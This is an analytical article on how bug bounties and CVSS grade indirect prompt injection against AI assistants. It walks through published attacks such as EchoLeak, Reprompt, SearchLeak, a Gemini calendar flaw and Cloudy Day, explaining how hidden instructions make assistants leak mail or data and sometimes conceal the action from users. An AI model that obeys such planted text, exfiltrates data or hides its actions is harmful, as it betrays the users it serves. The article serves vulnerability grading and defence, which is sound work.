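| Access control bypass | Takes data from resources that should be out of reach | Less than $5,000 |

The programme also covers attacks that switch on server features without authorisation or cause a lasting denial of service. Multipliers for a report's quality and novelty can raise a single payment to $30,000, according to Particle.news.

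The maximum bounty also depends on the product. Google's flagship tier contains the AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the core applications of Workspace, its office suite. The standard tier contains AI Studio, the coding assistant Jules and the less central Workspace applications. A third tier covers most other AI integrations. SecurityWeek reports that Google pays up to $20,000 for a report of a rogue action in a flagship product and up to $15,000 in a standard one. For data theft, the maximum is $15,000 in both tiers and $10,000 in the third.

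Bounty amounts partly reflect how harmful a company judges a flaw to be, but they aren't severity grades, because they also reflect which flaws the company wants researchers to look for. Google offers more for an injection that alters a victim's account than for one that steals data, while Microsoft puts privileged actions and data theft in the same row of its table.

If the browser assistant were a flagship Google product, stealing the mail would count as sensitive data exfiltration, worth up to $15,000. That category fits an assistant that hides the mail's contents in a web request, which changes nothing in the account. If the assistant instead forwards messages from the victim's own address, it acts in her name and probably leaves copies in her sent folder, so a finder could reasonably claim a rogue action and ask for the higher maximum.

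Typical payments are probably well below these limits. Researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000 at a live hacking event on AI products in Tokyo in April 2025, before the new programme began, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That is roughly $5,700 a report. The new programme paid $350,000 in total, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*.

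#### Interaction and content under Google's rules

The programme's list of categories mentions user interaction once, under context manipulation, which covers lasting changes "without significant user interaction", as quoted in Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*. For example, hidden text might make an assistant save a false note about the user and rely on it in later conversations. The attack would presumably not qualify if the user had to open a settings page and paste in the note herself. It could still qualify if she only made an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary, because the condition rules out only "significant" interaction.

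The descriptions of rogue actions and data exfiltration have no such condition, so the victim's request for a summary wouldn't by itself exclude the browser attack. Data exfiltration does require that the leak happen without the user's approval. A user who asks for a summary hasn't approved sending out her mail, but one who clicks "yes" on a clear request to send it arguably has. The reward table in Google's *Chrome Extensions Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* addresses interaction more directly, with separate columns for attacks that need minimal interaction and those that need several interactions.

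Google excludes problems that concern only content from its bounty. Kotsovinos and Flynn direct researchers instead to the feedback buttons inside each product, which record the model version and context that safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour. The remedy is usually long-term training of the whole model, whereas a bounty panel works best with a specific flaw that engineers can reproduce and fix.

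Press reports differ on whether this exclusion covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek lists prompt injections as out of scope, along with jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its rules. TechRadar names prompt injection as one of the risks the programme targets. Google's announcement excludes content-based concerns and doesn't mention prompt injection. Most likely, an injection doesn't qualify merely because it changes the output, but does qualify if it steals data or alters an account. Otherwise the two best-paid categories would leave out one of the most obvious ways to carry out such attacks.

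### The rules for Chrome

The open-source Chromium project publishes Chrome's own rules. They are the closest match for the running example because Chrome is a browser with AI features that read web pages. They explicitly distinguish changing an assistant's output from doing harm through it.

Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* says that page content, including invisible text, is expected to influence what Chrome's AI features produce. Chrome may detect or remove invisible text, but failing to do so isn't a vulnerability, because no filter can catch every case. Indirect injections that cause unintended actions or leak information may be security issues. A researcher who reports one should record the attack in a fresh session and supply all the files it uses.

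Two exclusions apply to attacks that rely more on the victim's actions. Tricking someone into pasting a malicious prompt into an AI feature's input field doesn't count, because Chrome trusts whatever the user enters there. An attack also doesn't count if the assistant only produces a link that would leak information when the user follows it. Chromium reasons that web pages can already show people links and redirect them. Under this rule, a report would probably fail if the browser assistant put the victim's mail into a link that she had to click, but it could succeed if the assistant sent the data itself.

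The team grades each flaw it accepts as critical, high, medium or low under Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues*. Its examples concern conventional browser flaws, so applying them to an injection takes some interpretation. High severity covers attacks that read data belonging to another website. Medium covers attacks that read limited amounts of information, including sensitive user information that an attacker can send out. An attack in which the attacker's page obtains a whole mailbox from a webmail site fits high better than medium. Chromium aims to deliver fixes for high-severity flaws to all users in under 60 days.

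Chromium distinguishes three degrees of user interaction. Ordinary interaction generally leaves the severity unchanged, though some flaws that need a specific gesture, such as dragging an object, are rated low. Unusual interaction normally lowers the severity by one level. An action counts as unusual only if an average user of Chrome or of the feature wouldn't typically do it and a persuasive web page couldn't easily convince them to. If a flaw requires interaction that a user wouldn't realistically agree to, Chromium generally treats it as an ordinary bug, not a security bug.

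Asking a browser assistant to summarise the current page is a typical use of the feature, so the browser attack probably keeps its high severity. An attack that worked only when the victim asked for the page "as a numbered list" might keep it too, because although few users would choose that wording unprompted, the page could suggest it. Chromium's test accounts for the attacker's ability to persuade users, which makes it more informative for these attacks than Microsoft's distinction between attacks that need no clicks and those that need some.

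The guidelines also cover several other factors:

- A flaw that affects only one group of users, such as those on Linux, keeps its full severity.
- A flaw in a feature that is off by default keeps its severity level but is exempt from the usual deadlines for a fix.
- Poor reliability appears only in examples. One is a memory flaw that an attacker can't reliably trigger and that occurs when the browser shuts down, which is low.
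- A defence that deterministically blocks exploitation of one kind of memory error removes a flaw's security status. An injection filter offers no such certainty.

If attackers are already using a flaw, Chromium gives it top priority and aims to fix it within seven days, whatever its severity grade, which stays the same.

When Google introduced defences against indirect prompt injection for Chrome's AI browsing in December 2025, it offered $20,000 to researchers who could breach the new security boundaries, according to TechRepublic's *Google Chrome’s New AI Security Aims to Stop Hackers Cold* (2025).

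### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for abuse and safety problems, including those that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. One category covers third-party prompt injection. The attacker's text must reliably hijack a victim's agent (an assistant that acts on the user's behalf) and make it perform a harmful action or leak sensitive information. OpenAI names its browser and ChatGPT Agent as examples. The behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time".

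An injection that makes the browser assistant send email one time in twenty would fall far short of OpenAI's success-rate threshold. The same attack is medium under CVSS 3.1 and important under Microsoft's table, unless a triager lowers the rating based on ease of exploitation. If new training cut an attack's success rate from 60% to 40%, new reports of it would no longer fit OpenAI's category, although the attack would still succeed against many victims.

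The announcement doesn't state how many attempts a researcher must make or what counts as one. The most natural reading is that counting starts when the agent reads the attacker's text, since the rule concerns text that hijacks an agent. Under that reading, the percentage doesn't depend on how many people would follow a link to the page or ask for a summary. An attack that works on 60% of summaries would meet the threshold even if only one visitor in a thousand asked for one.

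The rule determines whether a report qualifies, and OpenAI attaches no severity levels or payment amounts to it in the announcement. An attack that works too rarely to qualify under the rule may still earn a bounty, though this isn't guaranteed. OpenAI considers flaws outside its listed categories case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have a specific remedy. Its safety and security teams can also move a report from one bounty programme to the other.

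Another category covers other potentially harmful actions by agents, and the researcher must show that the harm is plausible and material. Scale is a criterion only in the category for agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI runs private programmes for some, such as those that could help someone cause biological harm. Reports that a model uses rude language or repeats easily found information don't qualify.

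### The browser attack under each set of rules

Each grade below applies if the company made the browser in the example, and if the assistant is on by default and sends mail without asking for approval. The other columns show whether the developer states a rule on each factor. For Google's reward programme, those columns cover the announced terms.

| Rules | Grade | User interaction | Attack complexity | Success rate | Built-in mitigations | Exposed users |
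|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI bug bar | Important | Yes | Partly, as ease of exploitation | No | No | No |
| Microsoft's older sample | Important | Yes | For some flaws | No | Yes, including warnings | For some flaws, with a line at 10% of users |
| Google's AI reward programme | Up to $15,000 in a flagship product | For context manipulation | No | No | No | No, though product tiers may partly reflect it |
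| Chromium's guidelines | Probably high | Yes | Yes, as unusual preconditions | Only in examples | Yes, if deterministic | Yes, but a smaller group doesn't lower the grade |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Qualifies if it works at least half the time | No | No | Yes, at least 50% | No | Not for injections |

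## Does luring a user or waiting for a command lower the grade?

An attack that needs the victim to take part scores lower under both versions of CVSS, and a single click is enough to reduce its severity level under Microsoft's AI table. The same rules cover quite different actions by the victim, who may follow a lure, give the assistant a command that triggers the attack, or approve an action the assistant proposes. An attacker has to persuade someone to follow a lure but can often just wait for a command, because people use their assistants for routine work. Approval gives victims a chance to stop the attack if they can tell what they are approving.

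Researchers have published several attacks that combine lures and commands in different ways. None of those below needs an approval.

| Attack | Lure | Trigger command | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, on Microsoft 365 Copilot | None; an email arrives | A question that makes Copilot retrieve the email | Zero-click |
| Calendar flaw in Google's Gemini | None; an invitation arrives | A question about the user's schedule | No "direct user interaction" |
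| Reprompt, on Microsoft's consumer Copilot | A link | Contained in the link; runs by itself | Single-click |
| SearchLeak, on Microsoft 365 Copilot | A link | Contained in the link; runs by itself | One-click |
| Cloudy Day, on Anthropic's Claude | An advertisement or link | Contained in the link; the victim presses Enter | None |
| The browser example | A link | "Summarise this page" | None |

### EchoLeak and the question nobody counted

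Microsoft 365 Copilot searches an employee's email, files and chats for material that helps it answer her questions. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs exploited this search. The attacker sent her an email from outside the company, and its instructions got past Microsoft's injection filter because they were worded as if for a human reader. When she later asked a question and Copilot retrieved the email, the instructions told Copilot to put the most sensitive information it could see into the address of an image. Her browser requested the image automatically, and a Microsoft Teams service passed the request, including the stolen data, to the attacker's server.

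The researchers arrived at this version by removing the victim's steps one at a time. Their first chain displayed a link that the victim had to click. Replacing the link with an image removed the click, but Microsoft allowed images only from approved addresses. A route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, got around that restriction but required the victim to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams route needed neither a click nor an invitation. A grader who saw only the first chain could reasonably have marked interaction as required, although the weakness in Copilot was the same.

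The victim still had to ask Copilot a question that would retrieve the attacker's email. Ravia assumes for simplicity that Copilot represents each text as a point in a mathematical space, with similar meanings close together, and retrieves the texts nearest to the question. An email on one subject occupies one point, so only questions close to that subject retrieve it. An attacker can cover more of the space by sending many emails or one long email that the system splits into chunks.

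Aim Labs chose the long email and repeated the instructions under headings about employee onboarding, HR questions, leave of absence and other subjects. The team had also tested a subtler method, adding random characters to copies of one text. On an OpenAI retrieval model, this reduced the similarity between a text and its altered copy to as little as 0.7, lower than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". The researchers didn't know which retrieval model Copilot used, so they relied on the headings. Ravia reports that Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but he gives no success rate.

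His claim that the attack did not rely on "specific user behavior" is therefore fair, but it is weaker than saying the user did nothing. Other accounts dropped the qualification. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attack with "no user interaction", and The Next Web wrote that Copilot processed the planted text automatically. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* was more careful, with "without (almost) any user interaction".

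### Why EchoLeak has two scores

Microsoft issued the CVE record for EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) and scored the flaw 9.3 under CVSS 3.1, but the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5. GCVE (2025) reproduces both vector strings, which agree on six of the eight metrics, including "none" for user interaction. Microsoft chose changed scope and a low integrity impact, while the NVD chose unchanged scope and no integrity impact.

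The formula shows how much each choice matters. With Microsoft's values, the impact sub-score is 1 − 0.44 × 0.78, or 0.657, and the impact is 4.72. Adding the exploitability of 3.89 and multiplying by 1.08 gives 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3. If Microsoft had marked interaction as required, exploitability would have fallen to 2.84 and the score to 8.2. The other combinations come out as follows:

| Scope | Integrity impact | No interaction | Interaction required |
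|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Low (Microsoft's values) | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| Changed | None | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| Unchanged | None (the NVD's values) | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Starting from the NVD's 7.5, changing only the scope adds 1.1 points and changing only the integrity impact adds 0.7, which together account for the whole gap with Microsoft's score. Neither organisation counted the victim's question, so it doesn't contribute to the gap. Counting it would have lowered Microsoft's score below the critical band and the NVD's below the high band.

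Neither organisation gives reasons in the record. Changed scope is defensible if the mailbox and files have access controls separate from Copilot's. The low integrity impact is harder to explain, since the attack copies data. The email told Copilot never to mention it as a source, which altered the answer the victim saw, and Microsoft may have counted that as an integrity impact.

CISA separately marked EchoLeak, but not the GitLab flaw, as automatable. An attacker could automatically send the same email to thousands of people, and it would matter little when each of them next used Copilot. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and knew of no attack on customers.

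### An invitation that waits

The Gemini flaw, published in January 2026, also relied on waiting. Liad Eliyahu of Miggo Security hid instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. The instructions stayed dormant until the user asked Gemini a question such as whether she had any meetings on Tuesday, The Hacker News reports. Gemini then summarised her meetings for a day and wrote the summary into a new calendar event. The attacker could read that event in many companies' calendar configurations. Gemini replied to the victim, "It's a free time slot", according to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026). Google confirmed the findings and mitigated the flaw.

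Eliyahu wrote that the attacker could read the data without the user "ever taking any action". The user did ask a question, so he presumably meant that she did nothing unusual and nothing at the attacker's request. Whether her question counts as user interaction matters less to this flaw's severity band than it did to EchoLeak's. The attack writes to the calendar as well as reading it, so a grader could justify a low integrity impact alongside the high confidentiality impact. With unchanged scope, the flaw would then score 8.2 without interaction and 7.1 with it, both in the high band.

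### Links that carry the command

The Reprompt attack combined the lure and the trigger command in one click. Copilot's consumer version accepted a prompt after "?q=" in a web address and ran it as soon as the page loaded. Varonis' *Reprompt* describes a link to a genuine Microsoft address that ran the attacker's prompt in the victim's logged-in session. The prompt made Copilot contact the attacker's server, which sent back further instructions in stages to extract the victim's location, then everything Copilot had learned about her, then a summary of her last conversation. Closing the tab didn't stop the theft. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web.

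Varonis contrasts Reprompt with EchoLeak because Reprompt "requires no user input prompts". By that measure, Reprompt, the "single-click" attack, requires less of the victim than EchoLeak, the "zero-click" one. The victim has to do one thing in each attack, which is to click in Reprompt and to ask a question in EchoLeak. She would probably have asked the question anyway, but the attacker has to get her to click.

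The same firm later found a similar flaw in the enterprise version. In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), a link makes Microsoft 365 Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put an email's title, which may contain a security code, into an image address. The browser requests the image before Copilot's clean-up step runs. Microsoft scored the flaw 6.5 and the NVD scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

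This time the two organisations probably disagreed about whether the attack requires a click. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists the vector behind the 7.5, with no interaction, unchanged scope and harm only to confidentiality. Changing interaction to "required" gives exactly 6.5. The temporal score of 5.7 on the same page supports this reading, because a base score of 6.5 becomes 5.7 after the multipliers for an unproven exploit (0.91) and an official fix (0.95). A base score of 7.5 would have given a temporal score of 6.5.

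If so, Microsoft counted the click in SearchLeak but not the question in EchoLeak, and the NVD counted neither. The NVD's value for SearchLeak is hard to defend, since nothing happens until the victim clicks. Microsoft also rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale, although data theft that needs a click would be "important" under its published AI table.

The security firm Oasis found that in the Cloudy Day attack, a link to claude.ai could fill in a prompt, but the victim still had to press Enter to submit it. TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* explains that an attacker could hide further instructions in that prompt, which Claude processed after the victim submitted it. Claude then searched the victim's past conversations for sensitive information and uploaded a file of it to the attacker's Anthropic account. A second flaw allowed the upload, and a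 third let an address on claude.com forward visitors to any site. Google checked only the hostname in advertisements, so the attacker could buy one that appeared to lead to Claude's website. When TechRadar reported the chain, Anthropic had fixed the injection and was working on the other two flaws.

The victim had to press Enter deliberately, but this gave her little protection because she couldn't see the dangerous part of the prompt. CVSS 3.1 can't record the extra keystroke, because Reprompt already requires user interaction.

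Attacks that chain several flaws are harder to grade, because each flaw may need a different action from the victim. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) lets graders publish a combined score if they also list the individual flaws and their scores. In its example, a remote flaw that needs passive interaction gives the attacker access to a local flaw that needs none, and the combined score keeps the passive value, so it still reflects the victim's involvement. The written rule is less clear. Under it, graders use the "least-restrictive" exploitability values, and a grader who applied it one metric at a time would choose no interaction.

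For Cloudy Day, the forwarding flaw makes the lure more convincing, but CVSS has no metric for how convincing a lure is. If the injection needs active interaction, faces no other obstacle and harms only confidentiality, it scores 6.9 under version 4.0 with or without the better lure.

### Where a lure belongs in CVSS 4.0

A lure most naturally counts as user interaction, because someone other than the attacker has to follow it. Whether that interaction is passive or active is less obvious. The nearest comparison in FIRST's specification is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker uses a flaw in a website to run code in the victim's browser. In the "stored" form, the code is on a site the victim uses, and FIRST generally treats the interaction as passive. In the "reflected" form, the victim typically follows a link that submits the code to the site, and FIRST lists this as active.

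By that comparison, hidden text in a comment on a popular forum needs passive interaction, while Reprompt, whose link carries the attacker's prompt, needs active interaction. The browser example falls between them because the victim reaches the attacker's page through a link, as in the reflected form, but the instructions are on the page itself, as in the stored form. If the attack faces no other obstacle, the choice between passive and active decides whether its grade is high or medium.

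The security vendor Finite State suggested a different test when FIRST previewed version 4.0. Under this test, interaction is passive if the attack depends on activity that "a savvy user" could not spot and avoid, and active if training or a specific warning could help. In Reprompt, a cautious user who checks the link's domain would still see a real Microsoft address, which favours a passive rating. Varonis advises users to look out for Microsoft links with long, encoded parameters, but few people could tell a harmful one from the many long links they receive at work.

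The argument for counting a successful lure as an attack requirement is weak. The attacker doesn't control whether anyone follows the lure, but that metric covers the conditions in which the software runs, not whether the attacker can persuade someone. Counting the same click under both user interaction and attack requirements would also lower the browser attack's score from 7.1 to 6.0 for one obstacle. Attack complexity is no better a fit, because it covers the security measures an attacker must get around, not the effort of writing a persuasive message. It might apply if the vulnerable product itself scanned links and the attacker had to disguise his.

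The form of the lure can also affect the attack vector. The vector is "network" for an assistant that reads a web page directly, but "local" for a desktop assistant that reads an attachment another program has saved. The victim's employee account doesn't count as a privilege the attacker needs. FIRST advises that "privileges required" is usually "none" when the attack relies on tricking someone, so EchoLeak is rated "none" even though only employees can use the company's Copilot.

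### Where a trigger command belongs

Microsoft and the NVD scored user interaction as "none" for EchoLeak, and that value could arguably carry over to version 4.0. Passive interaction requires the user to interact with both the vulnerable system and the attacker's payload. The victim asked Copilot a question that seemed to her like any other, and she never opened the attacker's email. One could say that Copilot was doing its normal work and the attacker only supplied bad input.

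FIRST's wording makes this hard to defend. The metric separates flaws that can be exploited "solely at the will of the attacker" from those that require another user, or a process that user starts, to participate. EchoLeak's attacker could send the email at any time but couldn't make Copilot read it. FIRST's examples of passive interaction include a person who uses an application over a compromised network without knowingly touching anything malicious. Finite State gives the example of an exploit that runs when a user logs in, which is at least as routine as asking Copilot a question.

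Passive therefore fits an ordinary command best. If EchoLeak harmed only confidentiality in the vulnerable system and the attack faced no other obstacle, a Passive rating would lower its version 4.0 score from 8.7 to 7.1.

An Active rating is more plausible when the injection depends on a more specific command. An injection that works only if the victim asks for a summary as a table with five columns resembles FIRST's example of importing a file in a specific way.

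Attack requirements deserve more consideration here than for lures, because EchoLeak's retrieval step is a condition of how the system runs. An email about one subject would have been retrieved only for related questions, so Aim Labs padded it to make retrieval more likely. But FIRST treats the requirement as absent if the attacker can expect the exploit to work in all or most cases, and a well-padded email might meet that standard. Without a published retrieval rate, a grader can't tell whether it does.

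The two metrics can describe different parts of the same event. User interaction can record that someone must ask a question, and attack requirements can record that the system must then select the attacker's text from everything it could retrieve. Scoring both would put the confidentiality-only version of EchoLeak at 6.0. In the browser example, a request to summarise the page always brings the planted text into the prompt, so only user interaction counts. Attack complexity doesn't apply to the user's request in either case, because the request is not a security measure.

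### Where an approval belongs

Approvals are easier to classify because FIRST lists accepting a prompt as active interaction. If the browser asked "Send this email?" and the attack worked only when the victim agreed, the interaction would be active and the score would be 6.9, provided the attack faced no other obstacles.

The argument for rating attack complexity as high is that a confirmation prompt exists mainly for security, and an attacker may have to disguise his request to get it approved. But FIRST writes that the attack "will always fail" unless the attacker acts to overcome a condition of this kind, and some users accept prompts out of habit, so the attack can succeed without such action. A high rating fits better when the attacker finds a technical way around the prompt, for example by making the displayed request differ from what the assistant does.

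A flaw in Cursor, an AI coding tool, shows that a user's approval can fail to stop an attack. The Hacker News reports Pillar Security's finding that planted text could change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read, through shell commands that Cursor trusted implicitly. When the user later approved a harmless command such as "git branch", the altered settings made it run the attacker's code. A grader could reasonably call this interaction passive, because the user did not knowingly approve the attack, and the attack complexity high, because the attacker had engineered a way around a safeguard. Those values would give a browser attack that steals only mail a score of 6.0.

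### How often people click, ask and approve

Field data exists for some of these actions, including clicking. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised trial at UC San Diego Health. The researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees and compared different kinds of training with no training.

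Click rates depended heavily on the lure. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked a link to update their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked one about a change to the vacation policy. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, and by the eighth month more than half had clicked at least once. Training reduced the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average.

Even the most successful lure therefore failed with more than two-thirds of its recipients. That is a significant obstacle for an attacker who gets one attempt at one person, but much less of one for an attacker who can keep trying or needs only one victim in a large organisation. The trial measured ordinary phishing links at one healthcare provider. A link to a genuine Microsoft address might succeed more often, and an advertisement that people can scroll past less often.

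There is less data on trigger commands. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) classified 3.6% of a large sample of consumer messages as "argument or summary generation". At that rate, someone who sends thirty messages a week makes about one such request, though the category includes more than summaries. A browser with a summary button probably prompts more of these requests, and an office assistant that searches email will receive different ones.

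Where the text is planted matters as much as how common the command is. EchoLeak's email and the Gemini invitation could stay in the victim's account for weeks, and a suitable question at any time would trigger them. The browser attack works only if the victim asks for a summary while on the attacker's page, and most visitors may just read it and leave. An attacker can improve his chances by making the page long and tedious or by suggesting at the top that visitors ask for a summary. Even so, the need for "summarise this page" is a greater obstacle than the need for "what meetings do I have?" was for Eliyahu, although both are ordinary requests.

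Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts presumably concerned harmless actions, so the figure doesn't show how often users would approve malicious ones. It does suggest why users might approve carelessly. They have little reason to read each request closely when nearly all are fine, and an attacker's request can look much like the rest.

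### Is a routine command a barrier?

Aim Labs and Miggo described their attacks as if asking an ordinary question did not count as taking part. The best argument for this is that the victim can protect herself only by not using the product, because she sees no suspicious message or warning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's research agent in which the stolen data left from the provider's servers and might never have appeared in the user's browser or her company's monitoring. By this argument, lowering the grade because a person took part would credit the developer with a safeguard that doesn't exist.

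The opposing argument is that every step a user must take reduces the number of victims, even if it doesn't protect any particular user. Some employees rarely use Copilot, and others ask only about subjects unrelated to the planted email. An attack that waits for people also spreads more slowly than one that runs on arrival, which is the reason Microsoft gave for considering interaction in its older table. If two flaws are otherwise identical, a developer should first fix the one that doesn't depend on a user asking a question.

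Both arguments are sound, but the second is mainly about risk. It supports a modest reduction for a routine command and a larger one for a command that few people give. CVSS 4.0 does nearly the reverse. It takes 1.6 points off the browser attack's score for needing a request that people make every morning, and would take off only 0.2 more if the attack needed a deliberate, unusual act.

Graders can't change those weights, but they should count a routine command only once, as passive interaction, and not lower the grade again under attack requirements because the attacker has to wait. They should mention a lure separately in the written description, since the attacker needs one only when the planted text can't reach the victim by itself. When the victim has to approve an action, the grader should look at what the screen displays. The victim has a fair chance to refuse if the browser asks "Send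 40 messages to an address you have never used?" but almost none if it asks "Continue?" in the middle of a summary, even though CVSS 4.0 classes both as active interaction.

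## How should an attack that works only some of the time be graded?

In the browser example, the model sometimes ignores the hidden text, so the victim can open the attacker's page and ask for a summary without losing her mail. Suppose again that the model follows the hidden text one time in twenty. Neither version of CVSS has a metric for this rate, and OpenAI's bounty rule would exclude the attack because it works less than 50% of the time. A grader who wants to consider the rate has to find out what the tester counted. Published tests of one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, have produced rates from 0.5% to at least 50%.

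### Why the same text works once and fails the next time

LLM products usually draw each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token. Hidden text may raise the probability that the answer begins with a call to the mail tool, but if that probability is still small, most draws produce an ordinary summary. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so a single early draw can decide whether the attack goes ahead.

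The prompt also varies between uses. One user asks for "a summary" and another for "the main points", and the assistant may add earlier conversation or retrieved documents. The developer can change the product too. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, so a success rate measured in the summer could be out of date by autumn.

A 5% success rate alone isn't enough to tell whether an attack fails at random, in which case the attacker can keep trying until it works, or fails because of differences between installations, in which case retrying won't help.

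### What a large competition counted

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a public competition on indirect prompt injection with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

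In each scenario, the organisers prepared a conversation in which a user had already given an agent a harmless task. Participants could write into one place that an outsider might control, such as an email or a code comment. They saw the conversation beforehand and knew which harmful action to aim for. Real attackers rarely know so much, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that have a single turn to work. The rates also assume that the lure and the trigger command have already worked, so they correspond only to the compliance step in the browser attack.

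In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if it also stayed hidden from the user. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a second judge scored whether the agent's final answer concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and the judge found that it concealed the action in about 53% of those cases, which gives the overall 8.5%. For the browser attack, the rate of harmful actions alone would be more relevant, since the victim loses her mail whether or not the summary mentions it.

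The rate also depended on the task. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that used tools such as email or shopping functions, 3.13% on agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.51% on coding agents. Some models departed from this order, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rate was 16.2% when it operated a screen and 8.9% when it used tools. Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.6 showed a wider gap, according to VentureBeat, with no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment and a 17.8% success rate on the first attempt against a screen-operating agent. The rate also depends on how the instructions reach the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when attackers typed instructions directly to the model and higher ones when the instructions came through tools and outside content.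 A grader therefore can't assume that a rate measured on a coding assistant applies to a browser agent, even if both run the same model.

#### Drafts and finished attacks

Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, though only 0.5% of their roughly 12,000 attempts worked. The organisers calculated that rate from all attempts, including those in which a participant was still experimenting and hadn't asked for a judgement. It therefore measures how often people succeed while searching for a text that works, whereas a bug report usually concerns the text they found.

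Dziemian and colleagues later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half the time. That average could mean that each attack works on about half its runs, or that some attacks work reliably and the others succeeded by chance, so a grader still has to test the particular attack in the report.

Other testers of Opus 4.5 used different counting methods. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks. In 2025, Anthropic tested the model as a browser agent against an automated attacker that adapted its attempts.

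| Test of Opus 4.5 | What counted as one attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Any participant's try, drafts included | 0.5% |
| Rerun of attacks that had beaten any model | One finished attack, usually taken from another model | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark of strong attacks | One strong attack | 4.7% |
| Anthropic's 2025 browser test, model alone | One try by the adaptive attacker | 8.0% |
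| Rerun of attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 | One finished attack known to have worked on this model | At least 50% |

CVSS graders assume the attacker has already found the flaw, so a severity grade should use the kind of rate in the last row. Here that rate is based on only 44 attacks, but its difference from 0.5% is far too large to be explained by the small sample. A developer who answers a report by citing the model's 0.5% rate is describing how hard the attack was to find. That rate is useful for estimating how many such attacks will turn up, but it is little help in grading the one in the report.

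### The chance of at least one success

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If attempts are independent, an attack with a 1% success rate has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The browser attack, with a 5% success rate, has about a 40% chance within ten attempts and a better than even chance within fourteen.

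| Rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

How many attempts the attacker gets depends largely on the rest of the chain. In the browser attack, each attempt requires the victim to open his page and ask for a summary, which she may do only once. If the assistant summarised incoming mail automatically, he could send her twenty emails and have a 64% chance that at least one would work, without any action on her part. A required user action therefore limits the number of attempts as well as determining whether an attempt can start at all.

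#### When the formula fails

Measured results often fall below what the formula gives. VentureBeat reports the figures for Opus 4.6 from its system card, a document describing the developer's tests of a new model. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, by the formula |
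|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

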